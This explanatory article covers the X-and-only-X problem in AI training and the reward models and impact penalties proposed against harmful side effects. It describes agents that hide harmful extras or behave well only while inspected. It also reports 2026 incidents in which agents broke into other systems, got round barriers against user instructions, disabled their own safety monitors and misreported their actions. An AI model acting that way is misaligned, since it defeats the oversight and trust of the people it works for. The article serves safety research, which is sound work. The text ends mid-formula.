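# Reward models that score outcomes by predicted human value, and the X-and-only-X problem

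## The X-and-only-X problem

The X-and-only-X problem is a difficulty in training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People can often check that a system has achieved a given task, X, but they find it much harder to check that nothing besides X shaped the result and that the result contains no hidden purpose or harmful extra. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the problem in 2018 in a critique of a research plan by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI. MIRI published the critique with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs.

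The X-and-only-X problem arises when developers train a system on a score that covers only the task. The outcome of an agent's actions is the whole state of the world that follows from them, and the task is usually a small part of it. Everything else the agent changes is a side effect, which may be bad, neutral or good. One proposed solution is an outcome-value model, which learns to predict how people would evaluate any outcome, so that unwanted side effects lower the score whatever the task.

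### Rewards and task classifiers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a game or a computer, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how things went. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts those numbers to make the kinds of action that preceded high rewards more likely.

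A reward function is the rule that produces the reward. For chess, it can be as short as one point for a win and none for anything else. The training algorithm uses this number to adjust the network, but the network need not represent the number, let alone want to raise it. The blog Astral Codex Ten usefully but loosely describes such training as telling an AI to push a number in its memory as high as possible, and then raising the number each time it wins. A high reward is evidence about which behaviour training has strengthened, but it doesn't establish what the trained agent is trying to bring about, if anything.

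A task classifier is a reward function that checks only whether the agent achieved one particular task, such as writing a program that passes its tests or moving a box to a shelf. Developers like these checks because they are cheap and can score millions of attempts without human review.

Suppose a reward C(o) equals 1 if outcome o contains X, and 0 if it does not. If two outcomes both contain X, but one also contains something harmful, Y, C gives both of them 1. The reward therefore does not steer training towards the outcome without Y, and if Y makes X slightly more likely, training will favour the policy that produces Y.

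The X-and-only-X problem would remain even if the reward function measured X perfectly, so it differs from the problem of measuring the task badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. In the boat race, the score was a poor measure of X.

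### The Rubik's Cube example

Yudkowsky gave the problem only a few paragraphs in the text that MIRI published, and said he had not yet written it up properly. He wrote that X is the property that is easy to verify and train, but that people want "this was optimized for X and only X", without subtle bad Ys that would be hard to detect by applying a formula to the final output.

His example is a request for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Testing for X is simple, because one can run the program on many scrambled cubes and count how often it succeeds. The score can also reflect how many steps its solutions take. Suppose the program also reads and writes the computer's memory in a rhythm that sends out mobile-phone signals. (Electronic components give off faint radio waves as the current in them changes, so software can in principle turn a computer into a crude transmitter.) The program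 still solves the cubes in the same number of steps, so it gets full marks.

Someone who has thought of radio signals can check for them by holding an antenna next to the machine. But the program could instead leave a weakness for an intruder or copy private files, and the list of possible Ys is endless. While a test for X needs a description of one thing, a test for "only X" would need a description of every objectionable thing that might accompany it, including things nobody has yet imagined.

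Every program has side effects, such as drawing electricity and warming the processor, so "only X" cannot mean that X is the program's sole effect. Yudkowsky's word "optimized" refers to what the program is *for*, which depends partly on how it came to be. For example, two programs might emit equally strong radio noise, one by accident and the other because its designer was sending a message, and measuring the signal strength would not distinguish them.

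Human inspection of the output gives only limited protection. Yudkowsky argued that inspection gives no guarantee against any Y that a human cannot detect, and that for a system much more intelligent than its inspectors, such Ys cover "an enormous amount of lethal territory". A programmer can read a short cube solver line by line, but a product of realistic size, written by a system that knows more than its reviewers, is harder to check.

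### Why the unsafe system is easier to build

Yudkowsky concluded from this that a careless team would have an advantage over a careful team with the same learning methods. The careless team wants a system that does X and accepts whatever comes with it, so it can write a classifier for X and use that as the training signal. The careful team cannot write a comparable signal for "X and no hidden Ys", so it has to solve new research problems before it can start an equivalent training run. Better general learning methods would give both teams the same added power, but only the careless team could use it immediately, because the careful team would still lack the signal.

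He placed the problem in a class of added difficulties that come with safe development, but did not call it unsolvable. He thought it extremely plausible that the class as a whole would add about two years to development. He gave no calculation for this figure, and it is best read as a rough judgement that the delay would be long enough to lose a race.

Christiano accepted that a safety method can fail because it adds too much overhead. In the same exchange, he said that a scheme that made a system even ten times slower would be "almost totally doomed". So the two men agreed that an answer must rule out the Ys without adding more overhead than developers under pressure would accept. Sending every output to a committee of experts for a month might rule out the Ys, but those developers would certainly reject the delay.

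### Training for X can produce an agent that pursues Y

Christiano's first reply corrected the account of where Y comes from. In his usage, reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X, because the reward measures only X. But optimising for X "is liable to produce a Y-optimizer", an agent that itself aims at Y. The agent's actions are then optimised for both X and Y.

The correction separates two processes that the phrase "optimised for" conflates. Training selects a policy by its X score alone, and the policy then selects actions by whatever criteria training happened to build into it. Those criteria only had to produce good X scores during training. An agent that cares about X would score well, and so would an agent that cares about something else and finds that achieving X serves that goal, at least during training.

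Suppose a search procedure tries out cube-solving programs directly and keeps the ones with the best scores. It would be surprising if it found one with a working radio transmitter, because a transmitter needs a lot of precisely arranged code and no part of the score rewards that code. Now suppose that training instead produces an agent that writes programs, and that this agent has come to pursue contact with the outside world. The agent has a reason to include the transmitter, and the skill to do so without spoiling the solver. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent is actively looking for ways to get Y past the test.

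If Yudkowsky's standard of being optimised for X and only X is read literally, an agent trained by reinforcement learning already meets it, but this doesn't show that the agent is safe. The standard has to apply to what the agent does and makes as well as to the training that produced it. Christiano gave the general view behind this in another reply, where he said that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble" rather than appearing by magic. A developer who wants to exclude Y should therefore look for places where such pressure could arise.

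Christiano's own plan had two parts. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer with some access to the agent's internal workings judges whether an action has an undesirable consequence. The second is a set of techniques for the worst case. Developers would search for situations in which an agent is especially likely to act badly, prove that it will not, or understand its internals well enough to see why it will not. Christiano said both parts were hard, but he saw no reason yet for great pessimism about either. If somebody convinced him that one of them was impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

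### Imitating a person exactly

Developers could avoid the problem altogether, as both men agreed, by training an agent to do exactly what a particular person would do instead of rewarding it for achieving X. An exact imitation has all the properties of the original and no others. If an ordinary, decent programmer would write a cube solver without a transmitter, so would the imitation. Nobody has to list the Ys, because any departure from the person's behaviour counts as an error.

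Training an agent to win a person's approval does not have this advantage, because approval is again a score, and a capable agent can look for unusual outputs that earn it. Yudkowsky expected that a system much smarter than its judges, trained to make them report high approval, would end up manipulating them. He therefore considered imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan. In outline, an agent first learns to imitate a person. Many copies of it then work together on harder questions, a new agent learns to imitate the group, and the process repeats.

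Yudkowsky's main objection was that exact imitation requires more ability than outperforming the one being imitated. It is easier to build a Go program that could defeat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a machine that imitated a human exactly would have to be able to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain, and he saw no way for such a machine to fall short of superintelligence.

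That would create two problems for using imitation as a safety measure. Dangerous systems might become possible well before a system that can imitate a person exactly. The imitator would also be a very powerful system, and developers would have to build it before they had the safe method it was supposed to give them.

Yudkowsky thought the protection from an imperfect imitation of Christiano would depend on the kind of imperfection. If the imitation behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, and one somehow knew this was the only difference, the protection would be fairly good, since a slightly less intelligent Christiano would not hide transmitters in cube solvers. If the imitation's outputs were close to Christiano's only by some numerical measure of distance, he expected the protection to fail quickly against a clever adversary, because a small change in a program can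 be the one that matters. If the imitation was close only in that a human judge could not tell it from a person, the original problem would return, because there would be no protection against any Y the judge could not notice.

Imitators can be checked against real people, but this may take a lot of work. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing a method in an earlier conversation. It involved training a million varied predictors of human behaviour, testing the cases where they disagreed on actual people, and discarding the predictors that did badly. Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much work this would take. He supposed that a large system of imitated people exchanges a quadrillion messages, and that a dishonest predictor needs a chance to corrupt only a billion of them. The predictor can get that chance by moving one millionth of its probability away from the honest messages.

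Each honest message that people then produce multiplies the dishonest predictor's odds against an honest rival by about 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the odds barely change. After n samples, the odds in favour of the honest rival have grown by a factor of roughly e^(n/1,000,000). A million samples give about 2.7 to 1, and seven million give about 1,000 to 1. In a pool of a million predictors, some would do well by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the requirement to 14 million samples. Each sample uses one day of a person's thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years.

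Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer procedure would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, and he was not much worried by this part. He agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said that his approach did not depend on it. He had, however, become pessimistic about using large pools of predictors. He hoped for an imitation that could be much less competent than a person and make many mistakes, but would never optimise for something harmful. Such an imitation would still need informed oversight and the worst-case techniques behind it, so this way around the X-and-only-X problem still requires detecting Y.

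### Three cases under one name

The phrase now covers situations that call for different remedies, and variations on the cube solver bring out the differences.

The most ordinary case is a careless side effect, such as when the solver uses so much memory that other programs on the computer crash. The agent that wrote the solver did not aim for the crash; the reward gave no weight to the other programs. This hardly counts under Yudkowsky's strict wording, since no process optimised for the damage, but it belongs with the other cases because the reward has the same gap. Such damage often shows up soon afterwards, so an evaluator who checks the surroundings as well as the cube has a fair chance of seeing it.

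The transmitter is a hidden property of a product. The product looks right and works, but it contains something harmful that may do nothing until somebody uses the program in a particular place. Observing more of the world just after delivery may therefore not reveal the harm, so an evaluator would have to understand the product itself. However, a hidden property does not always indicate a hidden purpose. A programming agent can copy an insecure pattern from the code it learned from, and the resulting weakness is as real as a deliberate one.

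Christiano's correction brings out another case, in which the agent has a further aim and the transmitter is one of many means to it. If the developers find the transmitter and train the agent to leave it out, the aim may survive and lead to some other Y that they have not thought to test for. The agent might also write clean solvers for as long as it expects inspection. Examining products one at a time therefore gives only weak evidence about such an agent, since a harmless agent and one waiting for inspections to end would both behave well during the examination.

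The cases can overlap, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart from behaviour alone. OpenAI's agents provided several examples in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published results on a public site although its user had told it to report them only on an internal channel. The public benchmark had asked for publication, and the model got round a technical barrier to comply. The company paused access and later restored part of it. In August OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gone beyond their tasks and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems,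 Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished, and that Jain finds it hard to balance such persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI disclosed more incidents in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical and had taken months to find or disclose them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two agents that switched off or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. These incidents are good evidence that agents exceed their tasks, but much weaker evidence about why. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets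 the July break-in as the work of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers had not intended, and OpenAI itself wrote that training had reinforced complex cheating, which "may have contributed". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company has yet to look for the root cause of that model's behaviour, and The Korea Times reports that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the disabled monitors.

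## How rewarding predicted human value would work

Nobody can write a separate test for every harmful extra that might accompany a task. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) made this point about wishes eleven years before his exchange with Christiano. In its example, a mother is trapped in a burning building, and her child has a device that brings about any outcome its owner can specify. The child asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the child forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each prohibition rules out only one harmful way of granting the wish, so Yudkowsky concluded that a wish-granter is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement.

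An outcome-value model would learn to approximate those standards from people's judgements. Developers would collect descriptions of outcomes, ask people to rate or compare them, fit a model that predicts the answers, and train an agent with the model's score as its reward. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay explaining that it is about how complex human values are, and that he was not claiming an AI would be unable to predict them. The essay is therefore not an argument against trying to fit such a model, though it suggests that a good one would have to contain a lot of information.

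### Rating outcomes before training an agent

The simplest version of the proposal comes from *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between the AI safety writers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth. Tyre suggested it while asking Wentworth why mistakes in human ratings should be so dangerous. He was worried about the usual arrangement, in which people rate an agent's own outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. Raters catch some of the outputs that look good but are bad, and training suppresses those. Training reinforces the ones they miss, so it could gradually turn accidental misrepresentation into skilled deception.

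Tyre called his alternative "static feedback". Developers would take descriptions of outcomes from fiction, news reports or a program that generates them, and people would score how good each outcome is. Whatever produces the descriptions never learns from the scores, so it can't get better at misleading the raters. Developers would finish the reward model before using it to train an agent.

Two descriptions might both include a woman with fresh coffee on her desk, but with the vase in her hall broken in one and intact in the other. Raters could give each description a number or pick the better of the two.

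Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a small working example in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They asked workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. One pair compares biting into a tasty-looking apple that turns out to be sour with biting into a tasty-looking capsule of laundry detergent. Other workers re-ranked the scenarios, and the researchers threw out those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. They then trained language models to output one number for each scenario, and tested whether the numbers ranked the scenarios as people had.

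Like an outcome-value model, these models receive a description of what happened and no task description. But the workers judged how pleasant each scenario was for one person, from the viewpoint of a typical American, so a scenario about a happy thief could score well however much the victim lost. A model that supplies rewards would need labels for how good the outcome is for everyone it affects.

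### Turning comparisons into scores

If raters give numbers, developers can fit the model by ordinary regression, which adjusts it until its outputs lie as close as possible to the ratings. Comparisons take another step, because a choice between two outcomes reveals which one the rater prefers but not by how much. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every outcome o has a score r(o), and that the probability of a person choosing o₁ over o₂ is

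P(o₁ over o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))]

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If coffee with an intact vase scores 10 and coffee with a broken vase scores 5, the formula predicts that people will choose the intact vase 99.3% of the time.

Developers have to infer the scores from the raters' choices. A neural network takes in a description of an outcome and outputs its score, r(o), and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices, where P is the probability the network gave to the option the rater chose. With the scores above, a rater who picks the intact vase adds 0.007 to the sum, while one who picks the broken vase adds 5.0,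 and the algorithm then moves the two scores closer together. After enough comparisons, the network can also score outcomes that no rater has judged, although those scores aren't guaranteed to be right.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls Bradley–Terry a widely used approximate model of human data, and easy comparisons show one way it is inexact. Under the formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the scores grows, but real raters make careless mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which would reduce the 99.3% in the vase example to 94.4%.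 This correction accounts for lapses of attention but not for mistakes that most raters share.

The formula also does not fix a zero point, since adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The size of a unit depends on how consistently people choose, because a gap of one point always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. So a score of 10 has no meaning on its own. This matters when developers want to subtract a learned penalty from a hand-written task reward, because the two numbers have no common unit.

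### From preference learning to reward modelling

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, but mostly on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once. An agent practised in a simulator while a training algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip, called it a tie or said that they could not compare the two. A second network fitted its scores to all the choices so far, and those scores became the agent's reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written formula for them, using 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour.

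The researchers used comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. In the simulated robotics tasks, reward models fitted to comparisons also worked much better than models fitted to scores, even though that test used the true scores. In Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Each of these reward models was trained for a single behaviour. The paid raters read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and judged the clips by it. A model trained this way works much like a task classifier, except that it learns the test from examples and gives partial credit. A vase breaking in the background of a clip would lower the score only if raters noticed it and thought it relevant to the task.

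In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a general research programme called reward modelling. A model learns from a user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They listed side effects among the problems that arise when an agent's incentives differ from what its user intends, and hoped that a correct reward function would remove all of these problems.

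Leike and colleagues support this hope with a short argument. Consider the set of all histories, meaning complete sequences of actions and observations, in which the agent avoids every such problem. If the set contains at least one history, then some reward function leads the agent to it, such as one that rewards the agent every few steps only while its history belongs to the set. The argument is valid, but it proves only that a correct reward function exists. As they acknowledge, a model might be unable to represent that function, or to learn it from a practical amount of data. The argument also allows the reward to depend on the agent's entire history. Two histories can end in the same state, one by honest means and the other by theft, and a score for the final state will distinguish them only if the description of that state includes how it came about.

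The programme assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The second assumption is plausible for backflips but doubtful for the cube solver with a hidden radio transmitter.

An outcome-value model uses ordinary reward modelling, but developers ask raters how good the resulting state of the world is, rather than, for example, how well a clip shows a backflip. Many tasks can then share one set of labels. Developers already use general-purpose AI judges to score many kinds of work, but those judges usually receive the task along with the result.

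### Labelling before training or during it

Tyre's static version also differs from the 2017 system in that it collects all the labels before training begins. Christiano and colleagues got poor results from a similar setup, in which they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training and collected no further feedback. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward, and they didn't cover the agent's later behaviour. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

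This result counts against Tyre's version, but not decisively. The early comparisons in Pong came from a nearly untrained agent, so the raters had seen very little of the game. Descriptions from novels and news reports would cover a far wider range. Tyre himself raised a more serious objection immediately after making the proposal. The agent would learn to exploit the reward model, just as it would have learned to exploit the raters. Static labelling keeps people from having to judge outputs that training has selected to fool them, but the reward model must still score outputs that training has selected to fool it.

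Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to correct the reward model before any agent acts on it. Their method first learns how its environment works from random behaviour, then generates imaginary sequences of events for a user to label as good, neutral or unsafe. It includes some that the current reward model scores very highly, so that the user can find the model's mistakes. Others score very badly, seem unlike anything the user has labelled, or produce disagreement among several copies of the model. The method repeats this until the reward model stops changing much, and only then deploys an agent.

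In a simple navigation task, the resulting model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and agents trained with them failed 75% of the time. However, the users in these experiments were computer programs that knew the correct labels. A human user could be misled by a sequence that looks good but isn't, and searching for high-scoring sequences makes the user more likely to see one. The method loses part of the protection Tyre wanted, because earlier labels influence what the user judges next.

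Generating realistic scenes is also difficult outside simple simulators. Leike and colleagues suggested that people might give feedback on unseen situations more easily in ordinary language, much as they learn about bad outcomes from stories. They also estimated that labelling the roughly 500,000 hours of films longer than 40 minutes listed in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million, if labelling takes ten times as long as watching and costs $10 an hour. The labels would cover a broad range of what people film, including many accidents such as broken vases, but probably few subtly compromised programs.

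### Three rewards for the same errand

Once developers have a model of predicted value, they must decide whether and how to use it in the reward. For an outcome o, they can ignore the model and reward only the value of the completed task, T(o). They can instead reward the predicted value of the whole outcome, V(o). Or they can reward T(o) − λH(o), where H(o) is the predicted harm and λ sets the weight of the penalty for it.

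Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) studied similar rewards in *Be Considerate*, using a small grid world where agents share tools and materials. Their agent receives its own task reward plus a weighted estimate of how well others will be able to do afterwards. The agent gains by actively helping others if the weight is positive, and only its task counts if the weight is zero. In another variant the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

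Suppose a household robot is asked for coffee, which is worth 10 to its owner on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0. Plan A fetches the coffee and changes nothing else. Plan B is the fastest but breaks a vase worth 5. Plan C fetches the coffee and tidies the kitchen, which is worth another 3. Plan D breaks the vase and makes an improvement to the house worth 6. The table gives the reward for each plan under three ways of measuring harm, with λ set to 1.

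| Plan | Task success alone | Total predicted value | Task minus harm, measured on the whole outcome | Task minus harm, measured on the net side effect | Task minus harm, measured on each side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: breaks vase | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C: tidies kitchen | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D: breaks vase, improves house | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

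Task success alone gives every plan 10. If the developers add even a small bonus for speed, B scores highest. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recount a much worse case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot kills everyone between it and the coffee.

Total predicted value puts B last, as the proposal intends, without anyone having to write a rule about vases. It also spares developers from choosing λ themselves, as they must with a penalty. Raters compare whole outcomes, such as coffee with a broken vase against no coffee with an intact one, so their choices already reflect how much the vase matters relative to the coffee. With a penalty, if every route to the coffee carries a 5% risk of breaking the vase, the expected penalty is 0.25λ. Once λ exceeds 40, this outweighs the coffee, and the robot does best by staying where it is.

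But plan C has the highest total, and D also beats A, so an agent that maximises total value would not do only X. It may not do X at all, because a plan that left the coffee unmade and did 14 points' worth of repairs would beat all four. Yudkowsky accepted this implication for his safe wish-granter, writing that if it already shares all your values, "wishing is superfluous". Such an agent would use the request only as evidence of what its owner would value.

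One can reasonably reply that C and D are better outcomes. Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote in 2016, in a passage that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote, that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. If the owner dislikes having her kitchen rearranged without being asked, an accurate model would already have counted her annoyance in the +3 for tidying. D would win only if the improvement required breaking the vase, since an agent that could make the improvement and spare the vase would score 16. If V equals true human value, it is hard to say why anyone should prefer A.

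The case for A depends on V being a prediction. If the model overrates tidy kitchens, rewarding total value gives the robot a reason to tidy papers that someone left on the counter in a deliberate order. A penalty on harm doesn't reward tidying, so the model's error gives the robot no reason to start, although an overrated improvement can still hide a real loss if the two are added together. Unrequested benefits also make oversight harder. If the robot is supposed to bring coffee and do nothing else, any other change in the house is a reason to investigate. Overseers lose that signal if the robot is free to make whatever improvements it predicts people will like.

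When the agent receives the score also matters. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the value for others only when the agent finishes, and they note that an agent facing a bad final score may do better by never finishing. A robot that has broken the vase could wander round the house indefinitely to avoid being scored. They prove that this cannot be the best policy if every step carries a penalty, future rewards count as much as present ones, and some policy is certain to finish. Comparisons don't determine the score's zero point, so developers who don't ensure these conditions hold could create the problem by shifting all the scores downwards.

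### What a penalty for harm has to separate

A penalty needs a definition of harm. Under the common comparative definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) made this precise by choosing a default action, such as giving no treatment, and measuring how much better off the person would have been under it. Cases where the person would have been worse off count as zero, so they cannot offset harm in other cases. The reward is the person's total utility minus λ times the expected harm.

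Their medical example shows why this can be useful. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. A reward based only on survival would be the same for both drugs. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The first drug harms nobody. With λ at 1, the rewards are 0.8 for the first drug and 0.7 for the second. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the harmless drug.

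The calculation needs more than a model that scores outcomes, because it depends on what would have happened to the same patient under the default. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) emphasises that a clinical trial cannot show this. A trial measures how many patients recover with each treatment, but no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. Researchers can use the trial's results to bound the probability of harm, or they can define harm for the whole population, which requires only the recovery rates. The two drugs look the same again under such a definition. Penalising harm to individuals therefore requires assumptions about cause and effect that people's ratings of outcomes do not provide.

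The vase raises a different problem, which remains even if the robot can predict every consequence with certainty. Plan B leaves the owner 5 points better off than doing nothing would, so it counts as harmless under the definition. The same is true of all four plans, and each scores 10 in the column for the whole outcome. The medical definition prevents one patient's recovery from cancelling another's death, but it gives each person a single total, so the benefit of the coffee can still offset the loss of the vase.

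Taking the coffee out of the sum before calculating the penalty solves this case. B's side effects then total −5, and its reward falls to 5. Other choices of default could have a similar effect, but each requires specifying what the outcome would look like with the coffee and without the side effects. An outcome-value model does not provide that, because it gives one number for the coffee and the broken vase together. A developer who wants to subtract the coffee's share must say which changes belonged to the task. This is easy for coffee, but almost any change might count as part of a request such as "make the office run better".

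Even this version doesn't penalize Plan D, because the plan's side effects add up to +1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed the same gap in their own penalty, under which an agent could do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. Their formula partly fixes this if it counts each person's gains and losses separately. The vase owner's loss then counts in full when the improvement benefits another resident, but a gain to the owner still cancels it.

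Leike and colleagues saw a related weakness in large negative rewards, which bigger rewards later on can outweigh. They suggested that a system could also learn constraints that block certain actions outright, so that it would not break the vase however much good would follow. But people would then have to work out which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, which is part of the work that the single model was supposed to save them.

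The remaining option is to penalise each harmful side effect separately, which reduces D's reward to 5 and leaves A and C tied at 10. The developer then has to separate the task from its side effects, and also one side effect from another. The second separation can be as unclear as the first. Suppose D's improvement is a finer vase in place of the old one. One rater may see a loss of 5 and a gain of 6, while another sees a single replacement worth 1. The robot's reward is then 5 or 10, depending on which description the developer uses.

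## Penalising side effects without a model of human value

An impact penalty, unlike the harm penalties in the coffee example, doesn't require an estimate of how much people would mind each plan. It measures how much the agent has changed the world, or changed what can still be done in it, and subtracts that amount from the task reward whether or not anyone would object. Researchers developed the best-known versions between 2016 and 2020 and tested them in simulated worlds, most of them tiny.

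### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designers can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but they cannot list everything else that might go wrong, as with the hidden extras in the cube solver.

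The researchers had reason to expect that penalising change in general would help, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. This argument is about averages, so it can't be used to identify which changes are bad.

The simplest penalty is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because the agent would resist every other source of change, including people's actions. They suggested comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had been passive. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measured change can also depend on how the designers describe the world, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

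They also proposed learning a penalty across many tasks and keeping it separate from the parts of the system that learn the tasks. Neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over the furniture, so a penalty learned on one job might carry over to the other. If the penalty were trained on human judgements of damage, it would be an outcome-value model restricted to side effects.

Another of their ideas was to limit the agent's influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill any. The usual measure, empowerment, reflects how many distinguishable results an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

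### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two choices. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action and s′ is the baseline. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty, as λ did for harm. With a suitable β, an agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because it cannot earn the reward otherwise. An agent told to cross a room will walk round a vase, because the shortcut saves only a few steps.

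Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is based on lost options. For any two states x and y, R(x; y) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route from x to y takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is then

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

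which is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Gains in reachability do not offset losses.

Suppose a room contains vases that are each either intact or permanently broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of the room's possible states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking k gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. An older measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first vase and adds nothing for later ones. The relative reachability penalty rises with each vase, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. It also counts a cheap cup as much as a valuable vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring back part of the model of human value that the penalty was meant to avoid.

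"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" tests several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because states containing the sushi would be out of reach once the person ate it. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. The agent stopped interfering when the baseline was instead the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing from the start, because the person eats the sushi in that case too.

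The inaction baseline failed in another grid world, where the agent earned reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so breaking it brought the world back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They avoided it with a stepwise baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. Relative reachability with this baseline passed both belt tests and a test in which the agent had to push a box aside without jamming it in a corner.

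For every penalty, however, the experiments used the β that did best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. They show that a suitable β exists in each grid world, but not how a designer could find it without such a score. The stepwise baseline can also miss side effects. An agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much more complex than a grid world.

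### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of reachable states with a set of extra goals, called auxiliary rewards. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

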